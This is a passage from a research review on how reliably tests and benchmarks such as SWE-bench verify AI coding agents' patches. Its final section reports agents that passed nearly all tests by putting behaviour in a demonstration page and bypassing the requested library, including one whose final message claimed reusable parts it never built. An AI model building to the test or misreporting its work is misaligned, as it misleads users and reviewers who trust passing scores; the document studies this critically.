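Veritas is also lenient in counting a crash as detection. When a mutant made a test fail, the cause was an unexpected exception rather than a failed assertion 52.6% of the time. To see how much the assertions contributed, Rahman and colleagues switched them off in stages and measured how many separately planted faults the tests still detected. In commons-cli, a library for handling command-line options, detection fell from 90.6% to 48.6%. Across the eleven projects, tests with no working assertions still detected between 10% and 59.6% of the faults, mostly through exceptions. Without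 assertions, a test can detect only faults that cause an obvious failure, such as a crash.

The comparison with slicing supports the worry about influence. Both methods could assess 8,419 outcomes. The slicing tool counted 2,531 of these as checked, but Veritas could flip 482 of those 2,531 (19%) without any test failing. One was a check for missing input that the next method in the program repeated, so skipping the first check changed the program's path but not its answer. Veritas also counted 4,763 outcomes as checked that the slicing tool did not, partly because of the slicing tool's limitations.

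Ordinary mutation testing would have reported 12,822 surviving mutants for these projects. In 53.2% of them, the mutation did not change the path of any test, so adding assertions to the existing tests could not have helped.

### The assertions agents add

Nobody has yet applied Veritas to a large collection of agents' work. The evidence on agent-written tests is broader but shallower. Banik and colleagues examined 86,156 patches to test files, from 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in public repositories. They combined all the changes a pull request made to one file, searched the added lines for assertion patterns and sorted the patches into eight categories:

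| Strength | What the added lines contain |
|---|---|
| Weak | No assertion |
| Weak | Only checks that something exists |
| Weak | Only true-or-false assertions |
| Weak | Only checks that the program called a mock |
| Weak | Only a comparison with a stored snapshot of earlier output |
| Strong | A comparison with an expected value |
| Strong | A check for an error, a type or the presence of an item |
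| Strong | Two or more different kinds of strong check |

By this measure, 80.2% of the patches had a weak test oracle or no explicit one. That figure overstates the problem because a patch contains only what the agent changed. An agent that updates a function's name in a test file may add no assertions to a file that already has fifty. Newly created files don't have this problem, since the patch contains the whole file. Among those, the share with strong oracles ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex opened 65% of the pull requests, so it strongly affects the overall figure.

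The scheme is also limited by its reliance on pattern matching. It would classify both interval tests from the Veritas example as weak because they consist of true-or-false assertions, even though one of them checks every outcome it covers when the two run together. An equality check counts as strong even if it compares the wrong thing. When Banik and colleagues labelled 384 patches by hand, their program assigned the same category 86.7% of the time, but this shows only that it recognises the patterns.

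The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, before any of the leading models of late 2026, and the study has no comparison group of human developers. It supports the modest conclusion that a test file in an agent's pull request is poor evidence that anything checks the new behaviour. Reviewers often accepted pull requests with only weak oracles, merging 72.6% of them, against 59.7% of those with several kinds of strong check. The pull requests with strong checks were much larger, and after adjustment for size, agent, task and other factors, they were somewhat more likely to be merged.

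### Do agents use too many mocks?

A test that uses a mock is evidence about the real system only to the extent that the mock behaves like the component it replaces. In the worst case, as in the scripts Gao found, the mock supplies the answer. Hora and Robbes (2026) looked for signs that coding agents rely on mocks more than other developers do (*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*). They collected over 1.2 million commits made in 2025 in 2,168 repositories with configuration files for coding agents. They identified agents' commits by the listed authors and co-authors.

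Agents changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for everyone else. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the others.

Much of this difference may come from which projects agents work on. Within the same repository, Hora and Robbes found a small difference between agents and other contributors in projects with at least 50 agent commits (medians of 36% for agents and 28% for others), and a negligible one in projects with 10 to 49 (27% and 24%). They would also have counted an agent as human if it left no trace in the commit record.

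Hora and Robbes counted mocks by searching for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". They did not judge whether the real component would have served better, so the study does not establish that the mocks were excessive, despite its title. It counts a sensible mock, such as one of a payment provider, the same as an inappropriate one, such as a mock of the function under repair. Written instructions may help, but they may not be enough. The browser-use project instructs agents never to mock anything except the language model, yet Hora and Robbes found five agent commits there that added mocks, two of which did not appear to fall under the exception.

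### Test suites written from a specification

Stronger evidence about recent models comes from *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents a detailed written specification for each of 165 command-line programs, but not the program itself, and asked for a complete test suite. The researchers then ran each suite on a reference version of the program, discarded the tests that failed there, and ran the rest on an average of 74 mutants per program, each of which violated one requirement in the specification.

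In a separate task, the same agents wrote the program itself from the specification, and the researchers ran an existing reference suite on the result.

| Model | Mutants killed | Tests valid on the reference program | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
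| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The best agents wrote tests that were nearly all correct but missed about half of the planted faults. Misunderstanding the specification does not explain this, because when GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the reference program, its share of valid tests rose to 98.4%, but its tests caught only 38.1% of the planted faults, almost the same as before.

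Size is part of the explanation. Sol's suites had about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites, while those of Claude Opus 5 were only about 9% smaller. Many of the missed faults also appeared only with a combination of inputs that no test tried. The specification for ast-grep, a tool for searching code, requires its "run" command to accept several files. One mutant ignored the second file. Opus's suite ran the command on two files and caught the fault, but Sol's ran it on one and missed it.

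Other faults survived because the assertions checked too little. One mutant produced a script for the Zsh command shell instead of Elvish. Opus's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so the Zsh script passed.

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify, but the comparison behind this is less direct than it looks. They refined the mutants to be narrow, and for 73% of them, only one reference test catches the bug. A program can fail that one test and still pass hundreds of others, which would barely lower its score. The reference suites catch every mutant because the researchers dropped any mutant that its intended test missed, so another suite of equal quality could score well below 100%. No human testers attempted the task. The scores therefore do not show that agents' tests miss half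 of all ordinary bugs.

The specifications were also far more detailed than most documentation. On 30 programs, replacing the specifications with the developers' own documentation cut Sol's score from 25.5% to 4%.

### Assertions that record a fault

An agent that tests existing code often has no specification and must work out the expected result from the code. If the code is wrong, the test's assertion may require the wrong answer. Konstantinou and colleagues studied this with four older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, on code from 24 Java repositories. They found that the models' assertions were more likely to capture what the code did than what its developers intended. Meaningful names for tests and variables helped the models.

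The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) distinguishes the form of an oracle from the evidence for its expected value. A test of a sorting function can require the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input, and both requirements follow from what sorting means. If the test also requires records with equal keys to appear in a particular order, it may impose something the user never requested and so could reject a correct sorting function. An expected output copied from one run of the code would have this defect.

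Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often generated tests protect a fault. They started from 145 pull requests to three Python libraries and planted faults in the changed code. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then saw the old code, the faulty new code and the difference between them, and wrote a test for the changed lines. It could revise the test for up to six turns to make it pass. The researchers ran the result on both the faulty code and the correct code:

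| Effect of the test | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Enforces the fault | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Does not distinguish | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Is invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error. The generated test asserted that it should.

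The procedure favours tests that enforce the fault. Tools of this kind usually keep a test only if it passes on the current code, and the model revised its tests to make them pass. The tests in the first row exist only because Charoosaei and colleagues also kept attempts that were still failing when the turns ran out, which an ordinary tool would have discarded. The experiment does not separate the effect of this rule from the model's tendency to treat the code as correct. The faults were also artificial, and the project's tests had already missed every one, so the percentages do not apply to generated tests in general.

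Tests that enforced a fault usually kept doing so as the code changed. Charoosaei and colleagues carried 2,480 faults, each paired with its test, forward through later pull requests. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests, depending on the project, still accepted their fault. In most of the other cases, someone had rewritten the faulty code for unrelated reasons. The projects' own tests eventually caught 36.3% of the faults in SciPy, but only 6.1% in Qiskit and 7.6% in pandas.

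When someone fixes such a fault, the generated test fails on the correct code. The maintainer then has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong, and a coding agent told to keep the tests passing could put the fault back.

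## How many patches that pass a benchmark's tests fail a closer check?

Benchmarks for coding agents usually count a patch as a success when it passes a fixed set of tests, so flaws in the tests make the scores less accurate. Benchmarks also provide the best counts of false passes, because many agents have attempted the same tasks and researchers can recheck their published patches. Estimates of how many passing patches fail this second check range from about 1% to about half, depending mainly on what the researchers checked. Researchers have also found many tests that reject correct work, which lowers scores.

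### What SWE-bench counts as a success

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request, that the project's developers later resolved with a pull request. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees:

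- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, and check that other features still work.

The patch resolves the issue only if it passes every test in both sets.

This procedure ensures that the tests can distinguish the old code from the code with the human fix, but not that they give the right result for any other version, such as one with an agent's patch. The developers usually wrote the fail-to-pass tests to accompany one particular fix, so a wrong patch they never imagined may pass, as Qwen's flush patch did, and a correct one may fail.

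In 2024, OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept the 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. The engineers looked for vague issues, overly specific tests and unreliable test environments, all of which can make a good patch fail. The review did much less to remove tests that were too weak to catch a bad patch.

### A curve fit with one coordinate missing

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a false pass from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. Its PolyFit function fits a curve to a set of points, and an issue asked for it to handle missing values in x and y. The benchmark's test tried only data in which both x and y had missing values. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removes missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the resulting lists differ in length.

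Take four points on the line y = 2x, with x running from 1 to 4:

| What is missing | x values left | y values left | What the patch does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates of the second point | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 6, 8 | Fits the right points |
| Only x of the second point | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Raises an error |
| x of the second point, y of the third | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 8 | Pairs 3 with 4, which is not a point in the data |

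The benchmark's test resembles the first row. Yu, Zhu and colleagues added a test like the second row, and the patch failed it. The result in the third row follows from the patch's code. It is arguably worse, because the lengths match and the user would get a wrong curve without an error. A correct fix has to discard the whole point when either coordinate is missing.

### What more tests find

To find cases like this, Yu, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra tests, ran them on both the human fix and the agents' patches, and examined any differences by hand. They identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. Agents had submitted 584 patches that passed the original tests for those tasks, and 92 of those patches failed the new tests.

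They also found a bug in the program that reads test results from the log. When the entry for one test ran over two lines, the program could record a comment such as "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Fixing the bug exposed 79 wrong patches that the benchmark had recorded as passes. These patches came from leaderboards of December 2024, when the best agent scored 55%, so the counts are now mainly of historical interest.

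SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first ran each project's other test files as well, on 877 passing patches by three agents. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one test that the human fix passed. One patch changed how Django encoded session data in an older format, so the existing decoding function could no longer read the result. The 7.8% figure is the most reliable in any of the audits because it depends only on tests that the projects' own developers wrote.

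Wang and colleagues then built PatchDiff, a tool that uses a language model to write tests that the agent's patch passes and the human fix fails, or the reverse. It found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the human fix. A difference is not necessarily an error, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

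Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. For example, in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, creating a point with automatic evaluation turned off produced a false error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

Wang and colleagues estimate from the sample and the full test runs that about 11% of passing patches are wrong. They count none of the undecided patches as wrong, so the true share could be considerably higher.

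The largest audit uses more recent agents. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. They used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests in two stages:

1. GPT-5 wrote new tests from the issue, the human fix and the existing tests. A program then identified the nearby code that affects the changed lines or depends on them, and GPT-5 wrote further tests for any of this code that had not run.
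2. GPT-5 wrote mutants, which here are plausible but wrong patches that pass the benchmark's tests. If a mutant also passed the new tests, GPT-5 wrote another test to reject it.

The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the passing patches, or 19.78%. Most of the effect came from the initial step of asking for more tests, which lowered the agents' average score by 10.34 percentage points. Covering the code that had not run brought the total drop to 11.30 points, and the mutants brought it to 14.56. Two of the researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by cause and found faulty logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35.

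Some rejections depend on how one reads the issue. One Django issue asked for Django to use an environment variable to pass a password to the PostgreSQL database client. Environment variables must contain text, and 25 patches failed a new test because they did not convert a password stored as another type, such as an integer. Yu, Cao and colleagues count all 25 as wrong, but the issue, as they summarise it, does not mention such passwords, and a developer could reasonably assume that a password is already text.

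### From rejected patches to lower scores

A benchmark score is a share of all tasks, whereas these audits report a share of the patches that passed. If an agent passes a share *s* of the tasks and a closer check rejects a share *r* of its passing patches, then:

- new score = *s*(1 − *r*)
- drop in score = *s* × *r*

The 30 agents in the SWE-ABS audit passed 73.6% of the tasks on average, so rejecting 19.78% of their passing patches lowered the average score by 14.56 points (0.736 × 19.78). The leading agent's score fell more than most, from 78.8% to 62.2%, because 83 of its 394 passing patches were rejected. It dropped to fifth place.

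| Closer check | Passing patches | Share rejected | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's tests, on the 26 tasks with weak tests | 584 | 16% | Not comparable |
| All the developers' tests, three agents | 877 | 7.8% | 4.5 points |
| The same, plus the estimate from 77 patches | 877 | About 11% | About 6 points |
| UTBoost's tests, 30 leading agents | 11,041 | 1% | 0.7 points |
| SWE-ABS tests, 30 leading agents | 11,041 | 19.8% | 14.6 points |

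The two UTBoost rows show how much the failure rate depends on which patches are checked. The 16% applies only to tasks that Yu, Cao and colleagues had already identified as having weak tests. When they ran UTBoost's tests on passing patches for the whole benchmark, 105 of 11,041 failed, or about 1%.

The 2,184 rejections also include repeats of the same mistake, such as the 25 patches that left out the password conversion. The strengthened tests rejected patches on 251 of the 500 tasks.

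### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared the benchmark's results with the judgements of people who maintain the software. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 agent patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. METR did not tell them which patches came from agents.

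The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent patches that pass the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

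To be ready to merge, a patch must do more than fix the issue. The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was poor quality. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised that many rejections were for functional errors. But the figure of one half also includes patches that work but do not meet the project's standards, so it is not the share of passing patches that behave wrongly.

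The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more of the benchmark's tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed and had only quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality.

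The review was harsher than ordinary work because the agents had only one attempt and could not respond to comments, but more lenient because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable patches, and suggests that better instructions might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

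An earlier and much smaller study separates the types of problem more clearly. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the resulting patches and allowed each patch to have several problems:

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
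| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or wrong | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only one of the four passing patches had a fault in its core function, so someone who needed a working script for one afternoon might have accepted the other three. But none was ready to merge. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original developers to do a whole task. Four patches are too few for a reliable rate, but passing the tests seems to have indicated that the main function worked, but not that the patch met a maintainer's other requirements.

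### Correct patches that fail

Tests that reject correct patches are harder to identify than tests that accept wrong ones. One failing example proves that a passing patch is wrong, but when a patch fails, somebody has to decide whether the test requires something that wasn't requested in the issue.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

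- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation and so rejected other working ones.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

One issue was a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, to show the types programmers had declared. The human fix added a function named get_annotation, which the issue does not mention, and the test file imports that function by name. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any assertion runs. The result should be unknown by Gao's standard, but the benchmark counts it as a failure.

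In another task, the human pull request fixed three faults in a SymPy function that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The benchmark's description covers only one, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it found 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated 5% to 10%.

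METR found much less of this problem. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a failing patch on only one issue. The sample is small and does not focus on the tasks that models keep failing. METR's maintainers could reject a patch for poor quality even if it worked, so their verdicts understate how many of the failing patches worked.

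An overly specific test can also reward an agent for remembering the answer. The projects are public, and OpenAI found that models from several companies could reproduce parts of the human fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue did not explicitly request. The model's written reasoning referred to a later version of Django that had introduced the parameter. An agent that did not remember that version might write an equally good patch and fail the tests.

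### Loosening the tests

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for such tests across entire benchmarks. They asked whether every fix would pass if competent developers each wrote a correct one after reading only the task description. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and scored the task from 1 to 4. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task as overspecified if both models gave it at least 3.

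They tested the method on 206 tasks that earlier reviews had sorted. It flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the sound ones. In SWE-bench Verified, it flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%). The 30 best submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others.

In one flagged task, a Django form for entering dates crashed when somebody submitted an enormous year. The only requirement in the issue is that the form should not crash, but the test passes only if the form returns exactly "0-0-0". A patch that returned what the user had typed, as the form already does with other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

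Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests, because a low success rate could just mean that the flagged tasks are hard. The model was told to loosen only requirements that the description did not specify. Each loosened test still had to reject the old code and accept both the human fix and the patches that the original test had accepted. When Aggarwal and Hu reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, 1,331 (61%) passed.

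Loosening a test will let some patches pass even if the original test was not too strict. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen the tests for 79 tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of those came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read some of the patches and found that the ones for four of the five tasks fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 1,331 patches probably have the same defect.

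Counting all 1,331 as correct would add between 33 and 60 solved tasks to each of the 30 submissions, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points. This is an upper limit because the loosened tests could let wrong answers pass. One, for example, accepted any absolute file path containing "pylint". The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two that had judged them, so the experiment is not a fully independent check on the flags.

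### Do stronger tests reject good work?

When a model sees the human fix while writing tests, those tests can easily require details specific to that fix. Yu, Cao and colleagues anticipated this and had GPT-5 try to find and remove such requirements. They then inspected the results by hand and still found overly specific tests in 53 of the 500 tasks.

They corrected those tests before reporting the 19.78%. With the 53 tasks left out instead, the strengthened tests reject 1,683 patches (15.2%), and scores drop by 11.2 points on average. The difference between the two results shows roughly how much they depend on the corrections. The false-negative rate of 10.6% that Yu, Cao and colleagues report is a share of tasks (53 out of 500), so it doesn't measure what share of the 2,184 rejected patches were correct.

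In the sample that Wang and colleagues examined, rejecting every patch whose behaviour differed from the human fix would have caught all 22 wrong patches. It would also have rejected four correct ones and 51 whose correctness two researchers could not settle. Much of the disagreement between audits probably comes from cases like these, where the issue is too vague to establish what the software should do. With the integer password, for example, a strict reader would call the fix incomplete, while a lenient reader would say the test checks for something nobody requested.

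The two errors also don't cancel out, because they affect different patches. Stronger tests lower the average score by about 15 points, and looser ones raise individual scores by up to 12. Even if an agent's total score were accurate, the benchmark could have accepted dozens of its wrong patches and rejected dozens of its correct ones, so the total wouldn't help somebody decide whether to trust a particular patch.

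### Where the benchmarks stand now

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in several programming languages. It withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents then judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers, five for each task, put the number at 249.

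Some tests enforce details that the instructions omit, while others check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete patch can pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review with AI agents. Yu, Cao and colleagues had already found that harder tasks do not have better tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, their strengthened tests lowered the average score by 16.46 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

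Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks as overspecified, but they could not measure their false alarm rate on this benchmark because they had no set of tasks known to be sound. They also report that another group revised 102 of the tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

These faults matter most when scores are high and close together. In the six months before OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, the best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. That six-point gain is less than half the average drop under the SWE-ABS tests. It is also smaller than the largest gain that any of the 30 submissions could get from looser tests.

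## What do agents build when they can run the test that defines success?

SWE-bench hides its tests from the agents it scores, but developers usually let an agent run the tests while it works. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), a study from Microsoft, compared two coding agents on the same job with and without access to the tests that would score it. Agents that ran the tests passed nearly all of them, but in most of those runs, some of the tested behaviour was in a demonstration page instead of the requested library.

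The agents had to rebuild in Angular a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components. Users of the table can sort columns, select rows, resize columns by dragging and move between cells with the arrow keys. The original uses React, which like Angular is a framework for building web pages, and its source code served as the specification. The instructions required a library of parts that other programmers could use in their own applications, and ruled out "monolithic demos".

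The 222 tests use Playwright, a tool that operates a web browser, to click, drag, press keys and check what appears on the page. The React original passes all of them. A browser can't open a library by itself, so the tests need a demonstration page that displays the table. Agents with access to the tests built this page themselves, and the tests accepted any page with the expected addresses.

### Three sets of instructions

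Both agents were configurations of GitHub's Copilot CLI, which works from the command line. One used Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each made three attempts under each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. The task description was identical every time, and only the operating instructions and the available tools changed:

| | No tests | Tests as an aid | Tests as the check |
|---|---|---|---|
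| React source code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ready-made React demonstration pages | No | Yes | Yes |
| Command that runs the 222 tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Advice on checking | Build and test the components against the React original | The same, with the tests "as a development aid, not as the goal" | Run the tests, fix the component behind any failure, run them again |
| When to stop | When the agent believes the work is complete and correct | The same | When the tests pass and the agent has covered what the task requires |

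The test command showed each test's name and whether it passed, but the agents could not read the test code. Most names described a behaviour, such as "sort arrow moves to clicked column". Some also gave the expected value, such as a cell height of 34 pixels, which an agent could also have found in the React original. In the sample that Ma and colleagues published, no test name indicated whether the code belonged in the library or in the demonstration page.

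### Near-perfect scores with and without a library

Ma and colleagues counted the tests that each run passed. They also read the code for selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation, and recorded an area as bypassed if the demonstration page handled it without using the library. Each cell below has three numbers, one for each run.

| Condition | Claude: tests passed | Claude: areas bypassed, of 4 | GPT: tests passed | GPT: areas bypassed, of 4 |
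|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests as an aid | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests as the check | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without access to the tests, both agents delivered real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. They had checked their work with unit tests, which exercise small pieces of code, but these didn't cover most of what happens when someone clicks or drags. One Claude agent considered a fuller test in a browser but decided that its unit tests covered the logic. Its library passed 189 tests, the most of any built without access to them.

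With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222 of them. In seven of those 11, the demonstration page bypassed the library in at least one area, with 20 such areas across the seven runs. In 12 of the 20, the library contained code for the behaviour but the page never called it, and in the other eight the library had no such code. One GPT run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, although the agent's final message listed reusable table parts.

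A programmer who installed one of these libraries for a sortable table might therefore get sorting code that none of the 222 tests had run, or no sorting code at all. The programmer could not tell this from the score, because Claude scored 222 both in runs that used the library throughout and in a run that bypassed three areas of it.

The tests also did some good. In four of Claude's six runs with them, the library handled all four areas and scored 222, compared with 165 to 189 without them. But none of the six libraries included the file that Angular uses to package a library for distribution or any tests written by the agent, both of which other programmers would want. All three libraries that Claude built without the tests had the packaging file and 10 or 11 files of the agent's own tests.

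### Emptying the library's code

Finding that a page never calls the library is a conclusion from reading code, and the reader might have missed a connection. Ma and colleagues checked it with a no-op ablation. An ablation removes one part of a system to find out what depends on it, and a no-op is an instruction that does nothing. The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the library method that does the work, such as the one that sets a column's width.
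2. Replace its body with code that does nothing, but keep its name and inputs so that the program still builds.
3. Rerun the tests for that area on the agent's own demonstration page.

Two runs under the third condition give the clearest comparison because both had passed all 222 tests, including all 29 for resizing. In the GPT run, the library had a service for setting column widths, but the demonstration page calculated the new width itself by adding the distance dragged and applying a minimum. After Ma and colleagues emptied the library's methods, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In the Claude run, the page called the library to set the width, and 12 of the 29 tests failed after they emptied the method.

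| Library code emptied | Tests passed before | Tests passed after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, resizing (bypassed) | 29 | 29 |
| Claude, resizing (used) | 29 | 17 |
| Claude, keyboard navigation (used) | 34 | 19 |
| GPT, keyboard navigation (used) | 34 | 27 |
| The other 11 bypassed areas with library code | 28, 29 or 62, depending on the area | No change |

The 29 passes prove that the resizing score in the GPT run measured the demonstration page and did not depend on the library's resizing methods. Those methods may have worked well, but nobody built a page that called them, so their quality is unknown. Ma and colleagues call such a library "dead", which is accurate for the tested page, but another application might still be able to use it.

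The 12 failures prove that at least those 12 results depended on the library's method. The other 17 tests passed with or without it, so they are not evidence that the method works. A failure after the ablation shows that the test would have failed if the original code had done nothing, but not that the original code was correct.

Emptying a method is a crude form of mutation, and ordinary mutation testing would also have shown that the tests still passed. The ablation is more useful here because it removes the whole behaviour. If every test passes without any resizing code in the library, the resizing must come from somewhere else.

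Ma and colleagues emptied all 12 unused implementations but only three of the 24 areas where they judged that the page used the library. For the other 21, they relied on an automated search for imports and calls. The search counts any match as use, so the true number of bypassed areas could be higher than 20.

### Did access to the tests cause this?

Ma and colleagues call this behaviour "building to the test". They argue that the agents made the test result their goal and neglected anything it did not measure. The tests were accurate, and a correct library with a page that used it would have passed them all, so the agents did not need to exploit a mistake in them. The results fit this explanation, but the comparison with the no-test runs is weaker than it looks in the table.

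In the no-test runs, Ma and colleagues wrote the pages that the tests used, one for each library. They designed each page to call the library wherever possible. These pages could hardly have bypassed the library, so the zeros in the first row don't show that the agents would have built their own pages properly. In one of these runs, Claude reported building a demo application that used sorting and selection, but the researchers judged that run using their own page.

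The two groups can be compared fairly on whether the library contained the code at all. All six libraries built without the tests had their own code for selection, sorting and resizing, while three of the 12 runs with the tests lacked library code for at least one of these. One library built without the tests had no code for arrow-key navigation, but its entry in the table is still zero.

The researchers' pages also affected the scores. One page originally supplied navigation that the library lacked, and removing that navigation cut the library's score from 170 to 148. Ma and colleagues estimate that the remaining errors affect one to eight tests per run. That is too few to explain the difference between these scores and 222.

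One GPT agent had access to the tests but never ran them. It opened the command's help text, built a library, reviewed it and stopped after about nine minutes. It made no demonstration page, so Ma and colleagues wrote one, and the library passed 161 tests, within the range of the no-test runs. They conclude that access to the tests matters only if the agent uses them. This is plausible, but a single short run can't establish it. An agent that builds no page also can't duplicate the library's behaviour there, however it treats the tests.

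### The difference between the agents

GPT bypassed the library in five of its six runs with access to the tests, and in the sixth it never used the tests. Claude bypassed it in two of six, both under the instructions that treated the tests as the check. If the two agents were equally likely to bypass the library, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time. Copilot also gives each model its own system prompt and tools, so Ma and colleagues compare the two products and do not claim that the models caused the difference.

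Under both sets of instructions, two of six runs bypassed the library when the tests were an aid, and five of six did when the tests were the check. The instructions differed in several sentences, so the results don't show whether the warning not to treat the tests as the goal helped. Even with the warning, GPT bypassed the library in both runs where it ran the tests.

The agents' written remarks are some evidence that their aim had shifted. A GPT agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library lacked three of the four areas. But a Claude agent that wanted its pages to match "the test names exactly" built a library that handled all four, so these remarks are a poor guide to what an agent will deliver.

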